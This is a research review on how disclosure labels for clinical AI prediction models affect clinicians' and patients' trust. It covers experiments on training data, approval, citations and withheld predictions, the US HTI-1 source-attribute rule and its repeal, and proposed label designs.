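The way training data is presented can change trust, but respondents were as willing to choose an AI trained on skewed data as one whose training data went unmentioned. They may have assumed that undisclosed data would be skewed, which would be sensible. Or they may not have seen why skewed data mattered, and only the word "representative" reassured them. In that case, they would need more than a label to understand the problem. The choices alone can't show which explanation is right.

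The average could also hide opposite reactions, because a wealthy white man might think that data from people like him suited him well. In that case, one would expect women to mind mostly male data more than men did, but women's and men's preferences did not differ significantly.

### What a developer gains by staying silent

The rash experiment gives developers a clear reason to disclose representative data, but no such reason to disclose skewed data. Disclosing skewed data would neither put off nor attract these respondents, so even a small drawback, such as extra paperwork or fear of a lawsuit, would favour silence. A developer with skewed data could emphasise performance instead. If the effects add up, an AI with skewed data that beats specialists gains 32.5 points, against 31.0 for one with representative data that matches a general practitioner. However, the researchers averaged over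 combinations of facts and did not test whether the effects add up.

Companies have more incentive to withhold unfavourable information about a model when the audience is physicians. In the myeloma experiment, unfavourable information about representation lowered perceived reliability twice as much as favourable information raised it. A company that wanted only to maximise trust would publish the favourable information and omit the unfavourable.

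Doctors could protect themselves by treating missing information as a bad sign. If they trusted a model with missing information as little as one with unfavorable information, a developer would gain nothing by hiding moderately bad news. But the MedAssist physicians who read the short description trusted the tool about as much as the others did, so they gave no sign of doing this. Neither description contained plainly bad news, but the result suggests that developers may lose little trust by leaving facts out.

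Selective disclosure can mislead clinicians about which models to trust, even when every published fact is true. Suppose ten developers test their models on people over 85, but only the five with good results publish them. A doctor who reads all ten labels sees five good results and five gaps. Unless she trusts the models with gaps less, she will treat those that performed poorly as if they had never been tested. Rules that require every developer to disclose the same facts could prevent developers from withholding poor results.

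### Approval, oversight and the word "tested"

An endorsement can affect trust more than the facts it is supposed to be based on. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) showed 340 US patients labels for a hypothetical smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation. In one experiment, patients compared 16 pairs of labels and said which device they would trust more and which they would rather use.

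| Difference between labels | Change in chance of trusting the device (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Regulatory approval mentioned or not | +19.3 |
| High or low performance | +16.6 |
| Oversight by a health care provider mentioned or not | +15.5 |
| Added value over usual care mentioned or not | +14.1 |
| Data sharing by opting in or by opting out | +9.0 |
| Expert endorsement mentioned or not | +7.3 |
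| External or internal validation | +2.8 |
| Proactive or reactive safety audits | +0.1 (not significant) |

External validation also had a small effect on willingness to use the device, at 3.6 points. In a second experiment, patients rated four labels one at a time. External validation then had no detectable effect on trust or intended use, while high performance increased both. The second experiment is closer to real life, where a patient usually considers one device at a time.

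These patients may still have considered validation important. Every label mentioned validation and only the kind varied, whereas some labels left out approval entirely. A label that didn't mention validation might have done much worse. Zhu and colleagues also suspect that the phrase "tested and evaluated" reassured patients whichever kind of validation it described. The instructions had already told patients that their own health care provider recommended the device, so they may reasonably have left the technical checks to someone else.

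But a patient would have to know the difference between internal and external validation to see what the wording concealed. Most participants said the labels were easy to understand, and 78% had at least a bachelor's degree, but nobody tested whether they understood this difference. Stated performance also raised trust by 22.0 points among participants with high reading health literacy, but by only 11.1 among the rest.

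Mentioning regulatory approval on the label roughly doubled the odds of a patient agreeing more strongly that the label gave "all the information" they needed about the device, and cut the odds of wanting a second opinion by more than a third. In Yoo and colleagues' interviews, some patients stopped considering the technology once they read about its regulatory status. The researchers warn that patients may take approval to mean that the training data are representative. That would be a mistake because the public documents for cleared devices often omit participants' demographics.

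Patients in the rash experiment gave the least credit to certification by their local hospital, although a test on a hospital's own patients is the best guide to how a model will perform there. Bracic and colleagues did not say what the certification involved, so the patients had no particular reason to connect it with local testing. They may have seen the Mayo Clinic's name as a stronger sign of competence.

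Clinicians seem to value local evidence more, but this finding comes from interviews rather than experiments. *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a 2026 study, found that health professionals wanted local validation and their institution's endorsement. One senior cardiologist said a tool needed proof "that it works safely in our patients and in our hospital". These conditions can conflict if a hospital endorses a product without testing it. The experiments on approval and certification used patients, so the same 11 or 19 points may not apply to doctors.

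### Recommendations, polished prose and order

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on the wording of AI advice. In it, 438 clinicians and 516 lay people decided whether to send medical help or the police to men in a mental health emergency. Without AI advice, their decisions were unbiased. Advice from a biased model, phrased as a recommendation, led both groups to choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the biased model only flagged a risk of violence and left the decision open, their decisions stayed unbiased.

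The myeloma physicians mostly followed descriptive predictions even when these contradicted a randomised trial, so descriptive wording does not make clinicians resist a model in general. It may also weaken the influence of good advice. These experiments are indirect evidence about disclosure because they varied the wording of the advice, not the description of the model's training or validation.

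Fluent writing can be persuasive too. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial in which well-structured prose led acute-care physicians to trust fabricated research abstracts. Lay people may react in the same way. DHInsights, a trade publication, describes a study in which 300 people read medical advice without knowing its source and rated the AI's answers as more trustworthy than doctors' answers, even when the AI was wrong. Both are second-hand accounts, but the findings may also apply to validation summaries, since these are medical text too and a language model can now write a polished one for any product.

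There is less evidence on whether the order of facts on a label affects trust. The finding that physicians defer more to advice they see before forming their own judgement is about the timing of advice, not the order of facts. Yoo and colleagues' draft label for the smartwatch app put the regulator's clearance and the clinicians' endorsement on its opening screen, and limitations on a later one. Some readers may stop at the approval and never see the limitations, but Yoo and colleagues did not compare this order with another in their interviews.

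The rash experiment could help answer this question. The researchers shuffled the order of the six facts for each pair of visits to keep order from distorting the averages. They could now check whether "trained on a disproportionately white, male, and wealthy dataset" put more people off when it came first than when it came last. The evidence would still come from patients rather than clinicians, and they had only six short facts to read.

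### Admitting limits and showing sources

Disclosure can increase trust regardless of what it reveals. Several patients in Yoo and colleagues' study liked the screen that listed what the developers had not been able to verify, and one said, "I like the honesty of it." A physician in Hussain and colleagues' interviews also found the warning about training data reassuring, although admitting a limitation does not make a prediction more accurate.

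Citations raise a related problem because readers can take the presence of a source as proof of a claim. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians in dermatology an assistant called CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Each physician answered 16 questions, saw CORA's answers and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

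The results were less even where the physician and CORA had disagreed and one of them was right:

| | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong: physician gave up a correct answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| d′ calculated from these shares | 0.34 | 0.99 |

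When a source seemed to support the answer, physicians followed good advice more often and bad advice much more often. They were worse at telling good advice from bad, as measured by d′, than when no source seemed to support the answer. Relying on apparent support was still reasonable, because on questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the three saw support in at least one source, and 65.8% of the time otherwise.

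The physicians decided which sources were supportive, so the columns compare different answers, not the same answers with and without citations. Some wrong answers may have been more plausible than others, and a physician who found an answer convincing may have read its sources generously. The d′ values are imprecise because the table has only 48 wrong answers. Nobody saw CORA's answers without sources, so the study can't show how much the citations added to the effect of the advice.

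*Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger randomised trial, in which 356 clinicians gave 7,476 ratings of cancer treatment recommendations. Atomic fact-checking splits an AI's recommendation into separate claims and links each one to the guideline it came from. The share of clinicians who expressed trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%. Average trust rose by 0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 to 0.50 for more traditional ways of making AI transparent.

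The rise in trust does not show whether clinicians were better at judging which recommendations to trust. If all the recommendations were sound, the rise was an improvement, and a third of clinicians were still too sceptical. If some were wrong, whether it was an improvement depends on whether trust in those rose too. Being able to check each claim should help a careful reader find a false one. But Chanda and colleagues found that physicians can look at a source, decide that it supports a wrong answer and give up a right one.

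The method may also improve the recommendations themselves. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, presents it as a way to make answers more reliable as well as easier to explain. If it does, clinicians would have good reason to trust the checked answers more, and the rise in trust would not be due to presentation alone.

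An experiment can separate these possibilities by including known errors. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians judged six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations available, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Researchers could use a similar mix of cancer recommendations and show each one to some clinicians with fact-checks and to others without. They could then compare how much the fact-checks raised trust in the sound recommendations and in the faulty ones.

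## What do existing labels and rules disclose, and do clinicians see it?

Developers who choose which facts to publish can make a weak model look good. A standard format limits that choice by requiring certain fields, and a legal duty makes it harder to publish nothing. Since January 2025, US rules have required makers of certified health-record software to provide a form of label for their predictive tools. That duty ends on 28 December 2026. Nobody seems to have published figures on how often clinicians read the labels.

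### Two labels and a checklist

Model Facts is a one-page label for clinicians who use a model's predictions. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) traces the label to a question about a model that predicted death in hospital. The model was meant to prompt early conversations about goals of care, but someone asked whether it could also help decide who should go to intensive care.

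The team described an earlier pneumonia model that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Those patients did better because hospitals had sent them to intensive care. Using the model to choose patients for less intensive treatment would have endangered those with asthma.

The Model Facts label has sections for directions and warnings, which articles about models rarely include. The example label, for a sepsis model, warns clinicians not to use the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation. Other sections cover how the model calculates its score and how it performed. Sendak and colleagues write that the AUC gives "no actionable guidance" to a clinician who receives an alert, but their example includes it alongside the positive predictive value.

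Each hospital that adopts a model is supposed to produce a new label with results from its own patients. A committee like those that oversee medicines would approve both the model and the label.

The Applied Model Card comes from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies. The draft in the *Applied Model Card Template* (2024) has fields for the intended patients, known risks and biases, the funding source and the data used for development. Results go under three headings: usefulness and efficacy, fairness, and safety. Each heading has space for a result, an interpretation, the type of test and a description of the test data.

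The card does not require any particular measure. A company could report a high positive predictive value under the first heading and omit calibration, or compare men with women under the second and leave out the very old. If the company also writes the interpretation, it can frame the result as freely as it would in a brochure. The template has no field for the name of anyone who checked the entries.

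TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for research articles about prediction models. Researchers who follow it describe their patients, compare the validation cohort with the training cohort, and report performance for key subgroups. It is the most demanding of the three on these points, but it does not ensure that clinicians see any of this information. Sendak and colleagues criticized the original 2015 checklist for the same reason. They argued that the information should accompany the model when it is used, because clinicians often use a model without consulting the article about it.

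| | Model Facts | Applied Model Card (2024 draft) | TRIPOD+AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who fills it in | The team that builds or adopts the model | The developer | The researchers who write the article |
| Who checks it | A hospital committee, if the hospital has one | No reviewer specified | Journal editors and peer reviewers |
| Training cohort | No section of its own | Yes, in free text | Yes |
| External validation | Yes, once someone has done one | Only if the developer reports that type of test | Yes, if the study included one |
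| Subgroup results | No section of their own | Under fairness, with groups of the developer's choice | Yes, for key groups |

At the invented district hospital, a local Model Facts label would show the 88-year-old woman's doctor the AUC of 0.78 and could show that only 5.5% of alerts are correct. It would have no dedicated field for the fact that 1% of the training cohort was older than 85, or that the predicted risks are twice as high as they should be.

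A thorough TRIPOD+AI article by the two university hospitals would report the patients' ages and the model's calibration there, but it could not include the district hospital's results because that test came later. She would have to find both documents and combine them, which fits the Dutch clinicians' view that no single format was enough.

### The American rule on source attributes

In the United States, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification programme for health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. By 2021, 96% of hospitals had certified software, according to *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), a proposed rule the office issued under the name ASTP/ONC.

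ONC finalized an earlier rule, HTI-1, in late 2023. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes it as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records. Software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, must make 31 "source attributes" available to users. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include the tool's developer and funder, intended patients, training data, validation, performance and monitoring plans.

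The attributes cover more than either label does. They include how well the training data represent different groups, and measures of fairness as well as accuracy. But the rule only requires developers to disclose any external validation they have done, and they don't have to do one. If they have no such results, the software only has to indicate that the information is unavailable.

The attributes may also not appear next to the prediction they describe. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that developers can show them directly, put them behind further clicks or link to another page. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) advises clinicians to ask their leaders and software developers to "show me the source attributes!" A clinician who has to ask for the attributes will probably not see them while deciding whether to act on an alert.

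In December 2025, ONC proposed a new rule, HTI-5, that would abolish the source attributes and remove 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the final rule of October 2026 removes only 14 criteria and revises seven. The final rule still abolishes the source attributes, and developers will no longer have to manage the risks of their predictive tools as a condition of certification.

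The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. Developers of certified software therefore still have to provide the source attributes in early December.

After that date, a federal nondiscrimination rule will still apply to hospitals' use of decision support tools. ONC had told clinicians that the source attributes could help them comply with it. Hospitals will still have to look for discrimination, but they will no longer be guaranteed access to information about training data and fairness. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand the 31 attributes in their purchase contracts and again with every update. A large health system may win such a clause more easily than a small hospital that depends on one supplier.

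### Rules for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some prediction models as medical devices, but many tools inside health-record systems fall outside its review. Under US law, decision support software can be exempt from device regulation if it meets several conditions, including that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

In its 2022 guidance on this exemption, the FDA recommended giving clinicians the results of validation studies and describing the data used to develop an algorithm, so that they could judge whether the data represented their patients. Physicians in the myeloma experiment read similar information. In January 2026, the agency relaxed its policy on some of this software.

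For software that does count as a device, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published transparency principles in 2024. The principles encourage developers to communicate a device's performance, known biases and gaps in its data. In January 2025 the FDA also issued draft guidance that included an example model card.

None of these documents is binding. Without a firm requirement, developers have disclosed little publicly. Of the devices cleared up to 2023, fewer than one in 20 had public documents that reported participants' demographics.

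Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to give the organisations that use it instructions covering its accuracy, its foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups and its training data. Most AI that needs an outside assessment as a medical device counts as high-risk. The instructions usually go to a hospital, and Article 13 does not guarantee that doctors or nurses will see them.

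The Act originally set August 2027 as the start date for AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028 at the latest. Under either date, makers of these devices do not yet have this duty in December 2026.

### Has anyone read the labels?

ASTP/ONC's main argument for repeal was that it knew of no one using the source attributes. It wrote in the proposed rule that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. It also knew of no case in which the attributes had led a hospital to remove a poor algorithm or test one on local data.

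That statement is about missing evidence and does not come from a usage study. ASTP/ONC based its claim that most clinicians lack the time or training to use the attributes on reports from software developers, who have an interest in ending the requirement. It also made its proposal less than a year after the labels first appeared, which left hospitals little time to study their use and publish the results. Hospitals also have no particular reason to announce that they rejected a model after reading its label.

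The rule also did not make usage easy to study. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), the official certification guide, requires software to export feedback on one type of tool, which it calls evidence-based interventions. The minimum record contains the action taken, the user, the date and the location, but not whether the user looked at the source attributes.

Software companies could probably count how often users open a model's label, but the number of openings per alert could mislead. A nurse who reads the label once and then receives 500 alerts has opened it for 0.2% of them, yet she may know everything in it. It would be more informative to measure what share of clinicians have ever opened the label and whether they remember its main warning.

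There also seems to be no published audit of how completely developers filled in the 31 attributes, or of how many clicks clinicians needed to reach them from the prediction. If a label left the external validation blank, clinicians had little reason to return to it, and low readership would not show that they would ignore a complete label.

The evidence on CHAI's card has the same gap. In a letter to ONC opposing the repeal, the California Department of Justice (2026) reports that 36 health systems have used the card, including Kaiser Permanente and UMass Memorial. It also cites a CHAI survey of more than 150 responses, about 90% of which rated AI transparency as important. But the respondents were members of a coalition that promotes such transparency, and some worked for technology companies. Those who consider transparency important also may not read the documents that provide it.

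### The dispute over mandatory labels

One argument for compulsory labels is that hospitals depend on suppliers for information about their tools. After California's attorney general began an inquiry into healthcare algorithms in 2022, many hospitals reported relying on the supplier's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and said that important information was proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this affected bias.

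The inquiry began before HTI-1 took effect, so these answers show why hospitals might need labels but can't show whether the labels helped. Voluntary disclosure is a weak substitute for required disclosure because a developer with poor results can choose not to report them.

Opponents object to the labels' cost. The US health department expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). But that estimate covers the whole rule, including criteria unrelated to AI, so it does not show how much the labels cost.

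Some of the burden came from a separate requirement that certified software support predictive tools that used any item in a standard list of health data, even a patient's phone number. ASTP/ONC proposed to shorten that list, which would have reduced costs without changing the labels.

Developers also complained that the rule was unfair, because companies outside the certification programme could sell similar AI without providing the attributes. Their trade association called this "simply unacceptable". ONC acknowledged that it lacks the authority to extend the requirement to those companies, so Congress or another regulator would have to do so.

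The objection that nobody reads the labels is stronger. In interviews, clinicians predicted that much of this information would go unread. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments opposed the repeal, and some commenters argued that the labels' real readers were the hospital teams that buy, approve and monitor software. A team that rejects a poor model protects clinicians from it, even if they never see its label. The team can also compare the developer's promises with the model's later performance.

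This reply is plausible but untested, since ONC found no public evidence that administrators had used the attributes either. It does show that ONC was judging one document by the needs of two audiences. Sendak and colleagues make a similar distinction. They say that people deciding whether to adopt a model may need regulatory summaries and research articles, and they designed a single page for the clinicians who use it.

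The California Department of Justice argues that if clinicians find the cards hard to use, ONC should revise them instead of abolishing them. One possible revision is to give clinicians a short version and committees the full list.

A third objection is that labels can give false reassurance. An accurate label based on Epic's own figures for its first sepsis model could still have misled doctors at the University of Michigan, where the model performed much worse. Developers may also exaggerate. The California Department of Justice cites a settlement between the Texas attorney general and a healthcare AI company over false claims to providers.

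Removing the label, however, does not remove the false reassurance. In *Building Trust* (2026), 159 Michigan residents discussed what an AI label for patients should contain, in five online sessions of five and a half hours each. Many assumed that someone would thoroughly evaluate a tool's safety and effectiveness before a hospital used it, so they gave information about them less priority. The evidence is indirect because the participants were not clinicians, but it suggests that people may trust an unlabelled tool by default. With a label, a hospital or a court can at least hold the developer to its written claims.

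An independent check is the better remedy for false reassurance. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from insurance, where Medicare is testing AI that helps decide whether to approve treatments. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after human clinicians reviewed them. This tool does not predict patients' outcomes, but the example shows how a record of reviewed decisions can reveal a problem that a developer's description might not. HTI-1 did not require an independent party to confirm the performance figures on a label.

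### Adoption before testing

No published experiment seems to have tested how any of these formats affects clinicians' trust before the format was released. Sendak and colleagues wrote that Model Facts needed rigorous testing and that hospitals should not adopt it immediately. As an instructive example of research on communicating risk, they cited "Drug Facts" boxes, short summaries of a medicine's benefits and harms that researchers had evaluated in several randomised trials. TRIPOD+AI was based on a survey of experts and a consensus meeting, which is a reasonable way to decide what an article should report but does not test how doctors respond to that information.

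ONC did not run such a test before imposing its rule either. It predicted that better information would lead hospitals to choose more accurate models, and estimated that better sepsis detection alone would save up to $3 billion over ten years. When it proposed the repeal, again without a trial to support its position, it said that it had found no evidence of these benefits and that its assumption about the value of the attributes had been wrong.

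In the MedAssist experiment, the closest to a trial of a label, general facts about training data and AUC hardly changed physicians' opinions. But the experiment's ten sentences followed none of these formats and included no warnings or local results. The Dutch interviews used Model Facts and TRIPOD+AI, but they recorded which format clinicians preferred, not whether it helped them trust a good model more than a poor one.

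When the American rule ends on 28 December 2026, some developers may withdraw their labels and others may keep them. Researchers could compare how clinicians at the affected hospitals respond to correct and incorrect alerts before and after the change. A randomised trial would be more convincing, because hospitals that insist on keeping labels probably also supervise their models more closely. The trial could show the label beside each prediction on some wards and put it behind a link on others.

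## How should a disclosure be designed so that trust follows quality?

A disclosure can help clinicians tell a good model from a poor one only if the two look different on the screen. Suppose the district hospital has tested two deterioration models, A and B, on the same 20,000 past patients, 500 of whom deteriorated. If it used one format for both, the 88-year-old woman's doctor would see one of these columns (the figures are invented):

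| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| This patient (aged 88) | Suitable for use | Do not use over age 85. A missing score does not mean low risk. Assess her without it. |
| Patients over 85 at this hospital | Flagged 68 of the 100 who deteriorated (95% interval 58% to 76%) | Flagged 30 of the 100 who deteriorated (95% interval 22% to 40%) |
| All patients at this hospital | 10 of every 100 flagged patients deteriorated | 5 of every 100 flagged patients deteriorated |
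| Patients here with a stated risk of 20% | 19 in 100 deteriorated | 8 in 100 deteriorated |
| Six other hospitals | AUC from 0.82 to 0.86 | AUC from 0.64 to 0.86 |
| Training cohort | 60,000 patients, 6,000 of them over 85 | 60,000 patients, 600 of them over 85 |
| Checked by | Hospital model committee, October 2026 | Hospital model committee, October 2026 |

A brochure could accurately describe either model in the same words: "Trained on 60,000 patients and externally validated at six hospitals, with an AUC of up to 0.86. Results may vary. Use with clinical judgement." A doctor who read only the brochure would have no reason to trust A more than B. "Up to 0.86" gives the result from each model's best hospital and leaves out B's 0.64 at its worst. The brochure also omits the local test, in which B's alerts were right half as often as A's. Nobody could guess from "Results may vary" that a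 model missed 70 of the 100 very old patients who deteriorated.

A hospital can run the same comparison on a draft format before adopting it. Staff would fill in the format for one model that did well in local testing and one that did badly, remove the names, and ask 20 clinicians which model they would rather follow. If the clinicians were only guessing, 15 or more would pick the better model about 2% of the time. Comparing two disclosures side by side is easier than judging one on a ward, so a format that passes this test still needs another in which each clinician sees a single model.

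### A statement about this patient

If a disclosure only describes the training cohort in general terms, the doctor has to compare the cohort with her patient herself. A statement of how the patient compares with the cohort spares her that step, and this design choice has the most direct evidence from physicians. In the myeloma experiment, such statements raised or lowered perceived reliability appropriately, although most physicians kept the treatment they had chosen.

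Hussain and colleagues wrote the statements for their participants, but they point out that in practice it is difficult to judge whether a patient resembles the training cohort. The answer depends on how narrowly one defines "similar". Model B's training cohort included 600 people over 85. If 60% of them were women and 15% of those women had chronic lung disease, only 54 resembled an 88-year-old woman with that disease. If the definition included a few more characteristics, no patient would resemble anyone in the cohort. The hospital should define similarity by the characteristics that affected the model's performance in validation, as age did for model B.

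A favourable statement can mislead too, because a model can perform badly in a group even with plenty of training data from that group. The disclosure can reasonably call model A "suitable for use" because the hospital has results for patients over 85. Without those results, it should give only the number of such patients in the training cohort.

### Warnings and withheld predictions for unfamiliar patients

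Software can check each patient's data and withhold the prediction when the data are unfamiliar. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model that works this way. It converts a patient's data into a list of numbers and compares it with stored examples from the development data, one set from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. If the new patient is not similar enough to either set, the software labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no risk estimate. The cause may be an unusual patient, a typing error or a missing blood test.

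The researchers tested COMPOSER on patients from two American academic medical centres. It labelled about 20% of prediction periods indeterminate in patients without sepsis and 8% in patients with it. Across the groups tested, a median of 1.1% of patients with sepsis never received a prediction. In the intensive care unit of the hospital that had supplied no training data, COMPOSER gave 85% fewer false alarms than a simpler neural network. However, the share of alarms that were right was almost the same for both, at 24.3% and 23.0%, so a nurse would have little more reason to believe an alarm from COMPOSER, despite getting far fewer of them.

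The University of California San Diego later introduced COMPOSER in two emergency departments. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, report that 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital after the introduction, compared with an expected 11.4% without the model. They compared periods before and after the introduction, without randomisation, so something else may have contributed to the difference. The study also can't show how much of any benefit came from withholding uncertain predictions.

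Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how clinicians should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one. They suggest giving the reason, so that a doctor who learns that blood results are missing can order the tests. They also cite a study in which a message about outliers helped users detect and correct a model's mistakes. A later system from San Diego, described in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025), uses a language model to assess 19 possible diagnoses, including sepsis and conditions that resemble it, when COMPOSER's score falls in a range where it is unreliable.

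Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, who ran the heatmap experiment, also ran the best test of withholding predictions from clinicians. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), they asked 259 hospital clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and each disease had its own treatment. Clinicians first treated three patients alone and then six with AI predictions. Of these clinicians, 125 were randomly assigned to see every prediction, right or wrong. For the other 134, the software replaced the wrong predictions, and a few correct ones, with the message "the model defers to you".

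The table covers only the decisions for which the second group had no prediction, and the comparable decisions of the others:

| | Correct decisions | Treated a disease the patient did not have | Left a disease untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Predictions shown, mostly wrong | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the increase in unnecessary treatment but not the increase in missed treatment. Clinicians who saw "the model defers to you" left 42% of diseases untreated, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. They seem to have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, even though every one of them had ticked a box before the first case with AI confirming that it "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Jabbour and colleagues suggest another possible reason,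 that clinicians thought first of the diseases whose predictions they could still see. Missed treatment can do more harm than unnecessary treatment in these patients, so withholding predictions is not necessarily the safe choice.

Missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice and by only 2 among those who had. Experience may protect clinicians from this error, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to compare the two groups reliably.

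In the experiment, the researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. Real software can only estimate which predictions are doubtful and will miss some, so 55% may be optimistic. On the other hand, the message gave clinicians no reason for the missing prediction and no advice. Model B's disclosure includes an age limit and a note that a missing score does not mean low risk. That wording might prevent some missed treatment, but a similar explanation just before the cases with AI evidently didn't prevent all of it. A hospital that withholds predictions should therefore count missed treatments as well as false alarms.

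### A stated consequence

A caveat such as "performance may be reduced in kidney disease" leaves the doctor to decide what to do. Suppose a model treats a high level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, as a sign of new organ failure, but dialysis patients always have high levels. A more useful warning would be: "Do not use for dialysis patients. The model counts their usual creatinine as new organ failure. Follow the standard observation chart." A nurse can act on this without knowing anything about the patients used to train the model.

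In case K of the myeloma experiment, the warning about the training cohort did not include instructions on what to do, and only three of 32 physicians changed the treatment. This is evidence against giving a warning alone, but only indirect evidence for adding an instruction, since the physicians might have overridden that too.

Instructions not to use a model fail when they are too broad. A developer worried about lawsuits could exclude pregnant women, everyone over 80 and anyone with kidney disease, whether or not the model performs badly in those groups. Clinicians on a geriatric ward would then see "do not use" for most of their patients and soon ignore it. A prohibition should be based on a poor result or a known fault, like the one with creatinine. If nobody has tested the model in a group, the disclosure should say so, as in "not tested in pregnancy", and then say what to use instead.

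### Subgroup results with numbers

A percentage for a subgroup needs the number of patients beside it. If one model caught 9 of 12 deteriorations in dialysis patients and another caught 90 of 120, both caught 75%, but the 95% confidence interval is 47% to 91% for the first and 67% to 82% for the second. The first model might therefore miss more than half of such cases, which the second almost certainly doesn't.

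The statistical argument for reporting the number and the interval doesn't show that clinicians will use them well. Many doctors interpret simpler figures badly, so some would probably read a wide interval as proof of a poor model when it only means there are too few cases to tell. Counts may be easier to understand, which is why the disclosures for models A and B use "68 of the 100" and "30 of the 100". A short verdict beside the interval, such as "too few patients to judge", would help readers who don't know what an interval is.

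Reporting many subgroups can also mislead clinicians, because results in small groups vary by chance. If a model catches 75% of cases in every group and a hospital tests it in ten groups of 12 cases, there is about an 80% chance that it will catch seven or fewer in at least one of them. Staff who searched for the worst group would then warn clinicians about a weakness that does not exist, and a developer who searched for the best group could claim a nonexistent strength. The hospital should choose the groups before it sees the results and show each clinician the results for the group most relevant to her patient.

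### Local results beside external ones

Results from the doctor's own hospital are the best guide to how a model performs there, and results from elsewhere show how much its performance varies. Model B's AUC of 0.64 at one hospital suggests it could get worse if the district hospital's patients or equipment change. External results also help when the local test is small. In interviews, clinicians often ask for local results, but these requests are weaker evidence of their value than a change in how clinicians use good and poor models would be.

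Even a model's benefit to patients can vary between hospitals. After two hospitals in the same San Diego health system introduced COMPOSER, the fall in sepsis deaths was statistically significant at only one of them. Doctors at the other hospital ought to know this, but a disclosure that gave only the combined result would leave it out.

Calling a model "local" can also reassure clinicians who should be questioning it. The Danish psychologists interviewed by Kelly and colleagues worried little about bias because the model had learned from their own clinic's data, which they considered representative of their patients. But a model trained on a clinic's past decisions can reproduce that clinic's mistakes. A disclosure should therefore report local training and local testing separately, and specify what the test compared the predictions with. Agreement with the clinic's own decisions is much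 weaker evidence than agreement with patients' outcomes.

### Quality facts before the prediction

Physicians in the myeloma experiment followed predictions before they knew anything about the model's quality, and some then kept a treatment based on a prediction they had come to doubt. Hussain and colleagues suggest that software could require clinicians to review a model's quality before showing them a prediction. Their experiment showed the prediction first, so it shows the problem but doesn't test this solution. The MedAssist physicians read about the tool first and many still followed its advice, but nothing they read gave them a reason to doubt the tool.

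The proposal comes from research on cognitive forcing, which means interrupting a quick judgement to make people think. Medicine and aviation already used the idea in checklists and in diagnostic "time-outs", when a doctor pauses to consider other explanations. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) summarises their results: people relied less on wrong suggestions than they did with ordinary explanations, but often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. The participants in the 2021 study were not clinicians. Hospitals also need clinicians to accept correct advice, and people who become wary of all advice will reject more of the correct advice too.

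In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Seeing an AI's answer first is therefore not always harmful. However, the trial varied the order of opinions, and clinicians might react differently to the order in which they see a prediction and facts about its quality.

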